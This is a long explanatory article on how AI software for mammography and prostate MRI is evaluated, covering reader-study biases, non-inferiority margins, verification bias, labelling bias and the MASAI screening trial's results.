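Software could plausibly lower sensitivity, as it seemed to do for Lehman's 107 radiologists, by leading readers to treat unmarked areas as safe. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises earlier experiments by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues in which missing or misplaced marks led readers to miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study with a similar result. When the software failed to mark a visible lesion without calcium specks, radiologists were less likely to call it abnormal.

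Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues found that the effect depended on the reader. According to Roy and colleagues, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal cases, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. The software marks many cancers that a weak reader would overlook. A strong reader finds most of these without help, and trusting the software on a subtle cancer is more likely to make them miss one they would have caught alone. Six readers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows how an average over all readers can hide a drop in sensitivity among some of them.

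Whether such harm shows up in a study depends on which cancers the researchers choose. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* is an older laboratory study with 19 radiologists and mammograms from women who later developed interval cancers. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that the original readers should have seen, but only 5 of the 20 with minimal signs. A test set made up mostly of the first group would give readers many useful marks and few occasions to be misled, but a clinic cannot control its mix of cancers.

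### Rare disease and crowded test sets

A trade-off that looks favourable in a reader study can look worse in the clinic, partly because cancer is much rarer there. Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* summarises the FDA file on another program of the older type, which 21 radiologists tested on 280 cases, half of them with cancer. Their AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.902 and their sensitivity from 86.5% to 90.1%, while specificity fell from 64.9% to 62.3%. The average reader found about five more cancers and raised about four more false alarms. Among 10,000 screened women, 60 of them with cancer, the same changes would mean about two more cancers found and 260 more false alarms.

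That is about 120 false alarms for each additional cancer, close to the 157 recalls Fenton's team estimated. Sensitivity rose 3.6 points in both the laboratory and Fenton's seven clinics, while specificity fell 2.6 points in the laboratory and 3.0 in the clinics. The results point in opposite directions mainly because cancer was much rarer in the clinics.

Context bias may also add false alarms in an enriched set. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), radiologists read 200 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Those who routinely read mammograms had a specificity of 66%, almost the same as the unaided readers in the 280-case study. Specificity was 91% in the American clinics that Lehman and colleagues studied. But Molins and colleagues counted "probably benign" findings as positive, and neither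 laboratory study varied the share of cancers, so these studies cannot show how much of the gap was due to context bias.

Radiologists may also miss a larger share of cancers in screening because cancer is rare there. In visual search tasks generally, people overlook a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A test set enriched with cancers would then understate how many cancers radiologists miss at work, and so how much good software could help.

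### Reading when nothing is at stake

Readings in a laboratory study don't affect patients, which may change how radiologists read. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) tested this by having nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. They had performed better in the clinic (P = 0.035), and their results there had varied less from one radiologist to another. If that is typical, reader studies underestimate how well radiologists perform unaided, and the software gets credit for correcting errors they would not have made in the clinic.

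Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that tests reflect clinical reading reasonably well. Ten Australian readers each reread 200 of their own cases under test conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between their test and clinical answers was 0.72 to 0.73 when they had the women's earlier images. Other readers who read the same set twice under identical conditions scored 0.77, so the test conditions lowered agreement only slightly.

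Soh and colleagues also saw signs of higher sensitivity in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of what the nine radiologists' results would suggest. They point out that readers in some earlier studies had software or extra images only in the clinic, which would have favoured the clinical results. But the design used by Soh and colleagues favoured the test. For each reader, they aimed to include ten cancers the reader had found in the clinic and ten the reader had missed there, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. A reader who usually finds most cancers would probably score above that in the test without reading any differently.

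Where radiologists read the images seems to matter little. In *Radiologist Self-training*, a study of 335 Australian radiologists, those who took mammography tests at workshops did about as well as those who took them at their own clinics. The stakes, the mix of cases and the missing information are therefore more likely causes of a laboratory effect, though no study here separates them.

Some reader studies withhold information that radiologists would have in the clinic. Agreement in Soh's study was lowest, at 0.69, when the readers did not have earlier mammograms, which radiologists use to recognise a lump that has looked the same for years. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that most studies find higher specificity with earlier images and no change in sensitivity. A reader study that withholds these images, or the patient's history, can therefore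 produce extra false alarms. Software that helps readers dismiss harmless findings will then look more useful than it would in a clinic where radiologists can already use earlier images to do this.

The choice of readers can have the same effect. In the study by Molins and colleagues, seven radiologists who did not routinely read mammograms had about the same sensitivity as the routine readers, but their specificity was only 56%, which left more false alarms for software to correct. In the Singapore study of FxMammo, residents showed the clearest gains. A company that recruits general radiologists may measure a real benefit that breast specialists would not get.

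### Too many marks

The old programs also produced many false marks. In the study with 19 radiologists, the software made 340 marks on 120 cases and correctly marked 16 cancers, or one cancer for every 21 marks. At a screening rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the same performance would give one cancer for roughly every 900 marks. The radiologist would already have seen most of those cancers. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view of the software, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each cancer they would otherwise have missed.

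A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of harmless marks is likely to dismiss the rare useful one too. This habit has less chance to form in a reader study, which lasts only a few sessions and has marks that are right more often. The habit might explain why recall rose in Fenton's study, when the software was new, but not in the later study by Lehman and colleagues. Lehman's team also cites a large reader study in which the marks had no overall influence on radiologists. This evidence is indirect, and Fenton's team found no change in the software's effect over time, although the seven facilities had used it for an average of only 18 months.

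### How much of this applies to current software?

ImageChecker was a much weaker program than those on sale now. In the study with 19 radiologists, it put at least one mark on 82% of the cancer-free cases. In the British evaluation of 115,973 past mammograms, Google's system flagged about 6%. Per 1,000 women, it raised about 56 false alarms and flagged at least 1.8 cancers that the first radiologist had missed. A radiologist would therefore have to dismiss at most about 31 false alarms for each such cancer, rather than thousands. The comparison is rough, because it counts women instead of marks and the British team followed them for longer, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain.

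Better software removes most of the false marks, so radiologists have much less reason to ignore the useful ones. Even though the disease is rare, finding more cancers no longer requires hundreds of extra false alarms, as the MASAI results show.

Cancers that the program fails to mark are a harder problem. A better program misses fewer of them, but radiologists who have learned that it is usually right may check its results less carefully. Recent experiments show that wrong advice still misleads experienced readers.

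Even with better software, a reader study differs from clinical practice. Researchers choose the cases and the readers, decide whether to supply earlier images, and ask for answers that affect no patient. An unrealistic test may even inflate the measured gain more for a strong program than it did for a weak one, because a strong program can correct more of the readers' errors. It has far more errors to correct when readers wrongly recall 35% of healthy women than when they wrongly recall 9%.

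## Is the software alone as accurate as a specialist?

In a standalone comparison, the software and unaided radiologists read the same cases separately, and researchers score both against the same reference standard. A reader study, by contrast, measures how well radiologists perform with the software's help. Standalone results matter most where nobody checks the software's answer, such as when it clears normal mammograms or replaces one of two readers. Much of the recent evidence comes from prostate MRI.

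### Setting up the comparison

A radiologist who answers yes or no has one sensitivity and one specificity, while a program's values depend on the threshold chosen along its ROC curve. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that the program's sensitivity equals the radiologists', then compare specificity. *AI Prostate MRI Misses Specificity* reports such a test on scans from a Swedish screening trial. The software had an AUC of about 0.83, but its specificity was lower than the radiologists' at the same sensitivity. In screening, where most men are healthy, lower specificity can lead to many extra biopsies.

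No study can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so researchers choose a *non-inferiority margin* before the study begins, which is the largest shortfall they are willing to accept. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the software passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity lies above −5. If its observed sensitivity is 1 point below the radiologists', a large study might give an interval from −4 to +2, which passes, while a small study might give −9 to +7, which fails. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that the software is worse. Software that is worse can also pass, for example with an interval from −4 to −1, which lies entirely below zero. In a screening programme with 60 cancers among 10,000 women, a margin of 5 points allows up to three more missed cancers.

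Software described as matching radiologists can still score noticeably lower than they do. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), a validation study with scans from several British hospitals, describes its software as matching the original radiologists, who had the support of a multidisciplinary team. At a threshold fixed beforehand, the software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67%, compared with 99% and 73% for the radiologists.

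Fixing the threshold beforehand, as that team did, is essential. Suppose a useless program gives random scores to two diseased and two healthy scans. With a threshold chosen in advance, it will be right half the time on average. If the developers instead pick the best threshold after seeing the results, it will be right 71% of the time on average. Ranked by score, the diseased and healthy scans can fall in six equally likely orders. In one, both diseased scans score highest, so a threshold just below them classifies all four scans correctly. The best threshold gets three right in three of the orders and two right in the other two, for a total of 17 right answers out of 24. The effect shrinks in larger test sets, but with 50 diseased and 50 healthy scans, choosing the threshold afterward still gives an average accuracy of about 56%.

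### Which radiologists?

Software may be more accurate than the average radiologist but less accurate than a good one, so the result can depend on which radiologists it is compared with. Averaging radiologists' sensitivity and specificity also tends to make them look worse than they are. For example, one radiologist might call many cases positive, with 93% sensitivity and 69% specificity, while an equally skilled colleague calls few, with 69% sensitivity and 93% specificity. Under the usual bell-curve model, both are on the same ROC curve, but their average is 81% on each measure. An equally skilled program could operate at the middle of that curve, with 84% on each measure, and would seem more accurate than the radiologists.

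Comparing the program with the best reader makes the program look worse than it is, because whoever scores highest on a particular set of cases is partly lucky. A panel of specialists who discuss each case sets a higher standard than any one of them, but it may be the wrong comparison if the software is meant to stand in for a single radiologist.

PI-CAI, a Dutch and Norwegian study published in 2024, compared AI software with two sets of radiologists' readings and got different results. According to the abstract of *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI*, 62 radiologists from 45 centres read a set of 400 scans for the study. The researchers also collected the reports that hospital radiologists had originally written with access to the patient's history and to colleagues' advice. The software outperformed the study radiologists, but the team could not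 show that it was non-inferior to the original reports, according to The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI*.

### The international prostate MRI study of 2026

The same group then trained a successor, PI-CAI-2B, on more than 18,000 scans from 14 countries and tested it on men from three clinical trials. *Radiology* published the results in October 2026. The software had to identify cancers of Gleason grade group 2 or above, the usual definition of clinically significant prostate cancer. The main measure was the share of men for whom its yes-or-no answer agreed with the final diagnosis. The table combines results from *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) with estimates from the study protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma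 and colleagues, 2025). The last column is derived from the protocol's figures for how common the disease was.

| Trial | Men | AUC | Agreement, software | Agreement, average radiologist (estimated) | Agreement if every man were called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (suspected cancer, 11 countries) | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening, Stockholm) | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% | 74.6% | 83% |
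| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening, London area) | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% | 73.0% | 96% |

The team's criterion was "interchangeability", which the software met if the lower end of its confidence interval was no more than 5 points below the average radiologist's agreement. It passed easily in all three trials. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, presents the gaps of about 15 points as a sign that the software may detect cancer better than unassisted radiologists. But the criterion is weak, because a program that called every man healthy would also have met it in every trial, as the last column shows.

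Saha and colleagues estimated the radiologists' figures from the 62 radiologists in PI-CAI, not from readings of these scans. Those radiologists had agreed with the final diagnosis in 89.5% of men with significant cancer and 58.1% of men without it. About 30% of the men in PRIME had significant cancer, so the estimated overall agreement is 0.3 × 89.5% + 0.7 × 58.1%, or 67.5%. The PI-CAI readings were made for a study, and they were less accurate than the other set of radiologists' readings that PI-CAI compared with the software.

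Most of the gap may come from the thresholds. Radiologists score a prostate scan from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and for PRIME the estimate counts a score of 3 or more as positive. That threshold catches most cancers but produces many false alarms. The software used the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, known as Youden's index. To justify this choice, the protocol includes a simulation in which 30% of patients have cancer. A simulated program with an AUC of 0.85, close to the real one's 0.86 in PRIME, matches the diagnosis in 77.2% of cases at Youden's index. At the radiologists' specificity it matches in 67.0%, almost the same as the average radiologist. Even a program with an AUC of 0.75 reaches 70.0% at Youden's index, which would probably have been enough to pass in PRIME.

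Saha and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They had reasons not to match operating points, since even a nearly perfect program would agree in only 69.9% of cases at the radiologists' specificity. They also advise hospitals against using Youden's index in practice. The published paper calls the performance comparable to standard radiology readings, a more modest claim than the 15-point gaps suggest. The AUCs are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on a threshold and because a program that called everyone healthy would score only 0.5.

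The software had mixed results against the radiologists who originally read the scans. Hall reports a comparison at a stricter threshold, in men whose diagnoses had been confirmed by tissue samples. In the Stockholm trial, the software found about 26% more of the significant cancers but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the London trial, it found a similar number of cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies.

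The averages also do not apply to every patient or hospital. The three test groups excluded men already diagnosed with prostate cancer. Another program, tested on 600 men, had an AUC of 0.813 overall but a significantly lower one in men under active surveillance, whose doctors monitor a known cancer instead of treating it (Hall, *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, 2026). PI-CAI-2B performed very well in 32% of hospitals and less accurately in 28% (van den Elsen, *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat*, 2026).

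### General-purpose models

PI-CAI-2B does one job, whereas general multimodal models, such as those behind chatbots that accept pictures and text, can attempt any image. Researchers usually test these general models on collections of images with questions. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, cite evidence that leading models can score highly on such benchmarks without receiving any images. A model can sometimes guess the answer from the question, such as a collapsed lung when the question mentions sudden breathlessness after a procedure near the lung. A test of image reading therefore needs a second run with the images removed, to find out how much of the score comes from the text.

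Radiologists use such clues too. Sharma and colleagues collected 103,592 spoken interpretations of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. For collapsed lungs, interpretations that mentioned the clinical context scored 16 points higher than those that did not. But most of the overall advantage seems to come from differences between cases. Across all conditions, interpretations that mentioned the context scored only 1.4 points higher than other interpretations of the same X-ray.

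In the same paper, experts compared the radiologists' reasoning with explanations from vision-language models, without knowing which was which. They found the radiologists' reasoning more factually accurate and better tied to the right part of the image. Training on the collected readings then made models more accurate, so some of the gap may exist because earlier models learned mostly from images paired with finished reports or labels.

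Sharma and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the original hospital report, which was written by one radiologist and which they acknowledge may be wrong. On this measure, the human readers scored 29.4% when they mentioned the clinical context and 24.9% when they did not. These scores do not mean that radiologists misread three out of four chest X-rays. A model that scored 35% would agree with the reports more closely, but it might do so by learning how that hospital words them. Scores on single X-rays are also weak evidence of performance on CT scans, where much of the work is finding the abnormality among hundreds of cross-sections.

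### Who decides the right answer?

Specialists often disagree, so a reference standard based on their opinion depends on whom the researchers ask. At the usual threshold, two randomly chosen radiologists in the PI-CAI readings gave the same yes-or-no answer for 73.4% of the scans, and for only 65.8% of the scans without significant cancer. A biopsy is firmer evidence, although needles can miss a tumour and pathologists disagree over grades.

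The larger difficulty is that doctors mostly take biopsies from people whose scan looked suspicious. If researchers then count everyone else as healthy, the radiologist who made the original call appears to have missed almost nothing, an error called *verification bias*. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 200 have a significant cancer. A radiologist flags 180 of them, along with 340 of the 800 healthy men, and only these 520 have biopsies. Researchers record the other 20 men with cancer as healthy. The software finds 175 of the 180 cancers the radiologist found and 15 of the 20 the radiologist missed, and raises 340 false alarms among the 800 healthy men.

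| | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True specificity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 90% | 100% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| Software | 95% | 97.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% |

The software is better than the radiologist but scores worse on both measures, because the 15 extra cases it finds count as false alarms. Verification bias may therefore have favored the radiologists in the British comparison, where their measured sensitivity was 99%.

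Saha and colleagues chose agreement as their main measure partly for this reason. About 33% of the men in PRIME, 67% in the Stockholm trial and 59% in the London trial had a negative scan and no biopsy. These men's "final diagnosis" was the consensus of at least two expert radiologists who read the MRI. Measuring agreement keeps these men in the analysis, but for most of the men screened, the software counted as right if it gave the same answer as radiologists.

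To calculate the AUC, the team filled in the missing diagnoses by *multiple imputation*. They assumed that a man with a negative scan had about a 3% chance of significant cancer, adjusted that for his age and level of PSA (a blood marker for prostate disease), and drew a diagnosis at random. They planned to do this 100 times, calculate the AUC each time and average the results. In the Stockholm trial, this would add roughly 23 cancers among the 765 unverified men. The method accounts for the uncertainty, but it can't identify which men had the cancers. Software that detected one of them would gain little in AUC, because the odds of an imputed cancer depend on age and PSA, not on the image.

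Longer follow-up would help, since doctors often find a missed cancer later. PI-CAI followed patients for at least three years. But follow-up helps only if researchers use it to decide which cases were positive. In *CONTEXT-PCa*, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) plan to test PI-CAI-2B with added clinical information on scans from a London hospital. A case can count as positive only on the basis of a tissue sample taken within three months of the scan. Many men without a biopsy count as negative because the radiologist gave them a score of 1 or 2. If the software flags such a man and doctors find his cancer a year later, the flag still counts as a false alarm. The limit has a reason, since a cancer diagnosed much later may not have been visible on the scan. The team plans to check how much the limit affects the results.

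A prospective trial can reduce the bias by also biopsying areas that only the software flags. In PARADIGM, a trial of 500 men covered in *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation*, a radiologist and the software read each scan independently, and doctors biopsy any area that either flags. In the example above, this would confirm the software's 15 extra cancers, but the five that both missed would still count as healthy.

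Panels introduce another bias if their members see the software's output before deciding. Suppose the members are undecided on 10% of the images and would otherwise agree with the software on half of those. If seeing its answer raises that share to 80%, the software's measured accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, even though the software hasn't changed. A panel that works from the images alone avoids this bias.

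### One experiment, two sets of answers

The labels can also favour software even when no one on the panel has seen its output. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. It was a crossover study with 28 days between sessions. In the AI session, students gave their own answer, saw the program's diagnosis and a heatmap, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the images so that the program matched the labels in a public repository only 70% of the time.

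One radiologist and two residents then regraded the images without seeing the old labels, the program's output or the students' answers. They put 23 of the 50 images in grade 1, the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. The table shows how the program's apparent benefit depends on the images and labels used. An odds ratio above 1 means students were right more often with the program.

| Images scored | Labels | Odds ratio | P value |
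|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 clear images | Panel | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| The same 27 images | Repository | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| 23 doubtful images | Repository | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| All 50, doubtful ones counted as healthy | Panel | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| All 50, doubtful ones counted as diseased | Panel | 1.11 | 0.27 |

With the repository's labels, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the 27 clear images with the panel's labels, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the main analysis found no significant difference. Changing the labels on those 27 images made little difference to the result. The benefit came mostly from the doubtful images, where seeing the program's answer turned 116 wrong answers into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones, according to the repository's labels.

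The likely reason is that the program had been trained on other images from the same repository and had learned how the repository labels borderline cases. Students who followed the program gave answers closer to the repository's labels, and the scoring counted this as improvement even on images where the panel could not decide. Standalone comparisons can have the same problem, because a program tested on labels from the source it was trained on has an advantage over a radiologist who learned elsewhere.

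Rescoring also halved the measured rate of automation bias. Students accepted a wrong answer from the program in 15.6% of cases by the repository's labels, but in 7.8% by the panel's labels on the clear images. About half of this drop came from leaving out the doubtful images and the rest from relabelling.

The panel's labels are not necessarily better than the repository's. Its members agreed only slightly on the exact grade, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so they may have been stricter. The experiment used untrained students, few images and a deliberately mediocre program, so its results don't indicate how large the effect would be for radiologists. They do show that a significant benefit can depend on how researchers handle borderline cases.

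### The same score with different mistakes

Even with perfect labels, equal error rates don't mean that a radiologist and a program make the same errors. Suppose each finds 80 of 100 cancers. If they miss the same 20, the program finds no cancers that the radiologist missed. If their misses are independent, the pair finds 96. If they never miss the same cancer, the pair finds all 100. A standalone comparison that reports only sensitivity and specificity can't distinguish these cases. Choosing a program to pair with a radiologist requires knowing how many of the radiologist's misses it catches.

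False alarms add up too. If each wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 healthy people, independently of the other, the pair flags about 98. If both had to agree, they would wrongly flag only two or three people but would find only 64 of the cancers. This is why screening programmes send disagreements to a consensus conference instead of applying either rule automatically.

Software and radiologists are unlikely to make fully independent errors, because a faint tumour is hard for both to see, but they don't miss all the same cases. AuntMinnie's *AI model comparable to radiologists for finding prostate cancer on MRI* describes a model with an AUC of 0.89 on scans from its own hospital and 0.86 on outside scans, against 0.89 and 0.84 for radiologists. The two were practically equal by that measure, yet combining their findings gave better results than the radiologists achieved alone. Sharma and colleagues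 have trained a model to predict from an X-ray whether a radiologist and an AI will disagree, which could help identify images that need a second look.

Another option is to divide the cases between software and radiologists. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, simulated a system in which the software diagnosed 195 of 400 prostate scans by itself. Its sensitivity and specificity on those scans were both 94.7%, so it would miss about one in twenty significant cancers, with no radiologist to catch them. These figures are not directly comparable with the 89.4% and 57.7% that radiologists reached in PI-CAI, because the software selected the scans it would diagnose and the radiologists had to read everything. Radiologists would probably also do better on the easier half. A fair test would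 compare them with the software on the same 195 scans.

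## Does AI improve breast cancer screening?

The strongest evidence so far that current software improves screening comes from the Swedish randomised trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, which made the trial more cautious than the simulated prostate workflow. Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers than those working without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Researchers don't yet know how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women who had them.

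### How MASAI divided the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women aged 40 to 80 came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. The trial excluded nobody who was eligible for screening, and 172 women declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934, half to standard double reading and half to AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, the program Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists switched on these marks only after looking at the images themselves. They could see the risk score throughout. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was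 an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, explain that they wanted the scores to influence the readers. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is likely. Designers of reader studies try to avoid this kind of context bias, but it was part of what the MASAI trial tested. In an early analysis, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations that scored 10, and one for about every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7.

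The radiologists inevitably knew which group they were reading. To stop them from choosing the group, the team had each radiologist roll a die before every session, with 1 to 3 meaning standard reading and 4 to 6 meaning AI.

### Three rounds of results

The team published its results in stages. The counts of interval cancers in the last row follow from the published rates.

| Published | Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
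|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first 80,020 women | Cancers found | 244 (6.1 per 1,000) | 203 (5.1 per 1,000) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| 2025, all women | Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| 2025, all women | Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| 2025, all women | False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| 2025, all women | Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
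| 2026, all women | Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

The 2023 analysis checked whether the trial was safe to continue. The team worried that single reading would miss cancers, and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women screened. The detection rate was twice that, so the trial continued.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the results for all the women. The AI group had 83 more recalls than the standard group and 76 more cancers, so it had only seven more false alarms. A lower threshold for recall could not plausibly explain so many extra cancers, since only about one in four recalls in the standard group led to a cancer diagnosis.

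The gain seems to have grown during the trial. Subtracting the first report from the second leaves about 26,000 women screened in the final months, with 94 cancers found in the AI group and 59 in the standard group, a ratio of nearly 1.6. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the software and trusting it more, but a rough test of the difference between the two periods gives P = 0.16, so the increase could also be due to chance.

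The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this would save about 970 hours of a radiologist's time. They did not measure actual reading time, and radiologists may well read more slowly when they know there is no second reader. The number of cases sent to consensus meetings barely changed.

### Did interval cancers fall?

MASAI's main measure was the rate of interval cancers. Because AI-supported reading saves so much work, the team planned to test first whether it was not unacceptably worse than double reading, and then whether it was better. The non-inferiority margin was a ratio of 1.20, or 20% more interval cancers than in the standard group. At that group's rate, this would be about one more for every 2,800 women screened.

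The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.18, just below the margin, so the trial met its main target. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end would have been about 1.21 and the trial would have missed that target, even though the AI group would still have had fewer interval cancers than the standard group.

Several reports presented this as a reduction. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that AI "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%". Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) also reported a 12% reduction, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, referred to "significant decreases". The 12% is the difference between 0.88 and 1. It is the best single estimate, but it rests on a difference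 of 11 cancers, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the software had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about four trials out of ten (P = 0.41). In absolute terms, the reduction was 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

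A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, and MASAI enrolled fewer.

A reduction of about this size is plausible, though. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of them and none in the other 69%, so better reading could probably prevent only a minority of interval cancers. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) cite a Swedish estimate, based on 429 interval cancers, that AI could prevent 11% of them if it flagged 4% of women, and 19% if it flagged 10%. Those figures assume that radiologists would act on every correct mark.

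Gommers and colleagues also report fewer of the more worrying interval cancers in the AI group. In that group, 38 were larger than 2 centimetres, compared with 48 in the standard group, and 43 were of faster-growing subtypes, compared with 59. They call these comparisons descriptive. Even a difference as large as the second would arise by chance more than one time in ten if AI had no effect.

### Where the higher sensitivity came from

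Sensitivity did differ significantly (P = 0.031). Both published figures follow from the table, by dividing the cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers:

- AI-supported reading: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Standard double reading: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the 6.7-point gain therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The other third comes from having fewer interval cancers, a difference that might be due to chance.

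The denominators also differ. Randomisation should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. A gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening had been about to cause symptoms before the next screen, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Most of the rest would presumably have been found at the next screen, later, or never.

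Sensitivity is calculated the same way whether the cancers found are harmful or harmless. If standard reading had found 65 more cancers, all harmless, its sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9% without any benefit to the women.

In situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, distort the measure in the opposite direction. Radiologists found 51% more of them in the AI group than in the standard group (68 versus 45), yet Allegretto gives a sensitivity for in situ cancer of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. These cancers seldom cause symptoms, so the ones radiologists miss rarely become interval cancers. Only seven did in the AI group and four in the standard group. The calculation therefore left out most of the in situ cancers missed in the standard group.

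### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the woman. It exposes her to surgery, and often radiotherapy or drugs, without benefit. No test can identify an overdiagnosed cancer in an individual, because doctors treat nearly all the cancers they find. Researchers have to infer overdiagnosis from the types of cancer found and from what happens later.

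Pathologists grade cancers by how abnormal the cells look, and grade I cancers usually grow slowest. The table leaves out a few cancers without a grade.

| Cancers found at screening in MASAI | AI-supported | Standard | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, grade I | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, grade II | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, grade III | 32 | 20 | 12 |
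| Invasive, grade I | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 | 10 |
| Invasive, grade III | 35 | 29 | 6 |

The early analysis had already shown more in situ cancers in the AI group, which Lång and colleagues said could be concerning. First-generation software had also found more in situ cancers, but without the increase in invasive cancers that MASAI later showed. In the full results, Hernström and colleagues reported that none of the extra in situ cancers were low-grade, the kind most likely to be harmless, and about half were grade III, which often become invasive. They accept that the nine extra grade II cases might add to overdiagnosis, but consider the number small. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) also interpreted the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

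This reply is convincing for in situ cancers, but they made up less than a third of the increase. Grade I invasive cancers were the largest group of extra cancers, and the only grade in the table with a statistically significant rise. Some of these tumours grow so slowly that an older woman might die of something else before they harmed her.

More reassuringly, most of the additional small invasive tumours measured 11 to 20 millimetres, so the software was not mainly finding the tiniest ones. Radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and six without. These aggressive tumours lack the three receptors targeted by many breast cancer drugs, and few are likely to be overdiagnosed.

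Later screening rounds will provide a better test. If the software mainly leads to earlier diagnoses, the early surplus should shrink, as it reportedly did among long-time users of first-generation software, and the two groups' totals should converge. Lång and colleagues call such a temporary surplus a prevalence effect. If many of the extra cancers were ones that standard screening would never find, the gap would persist.

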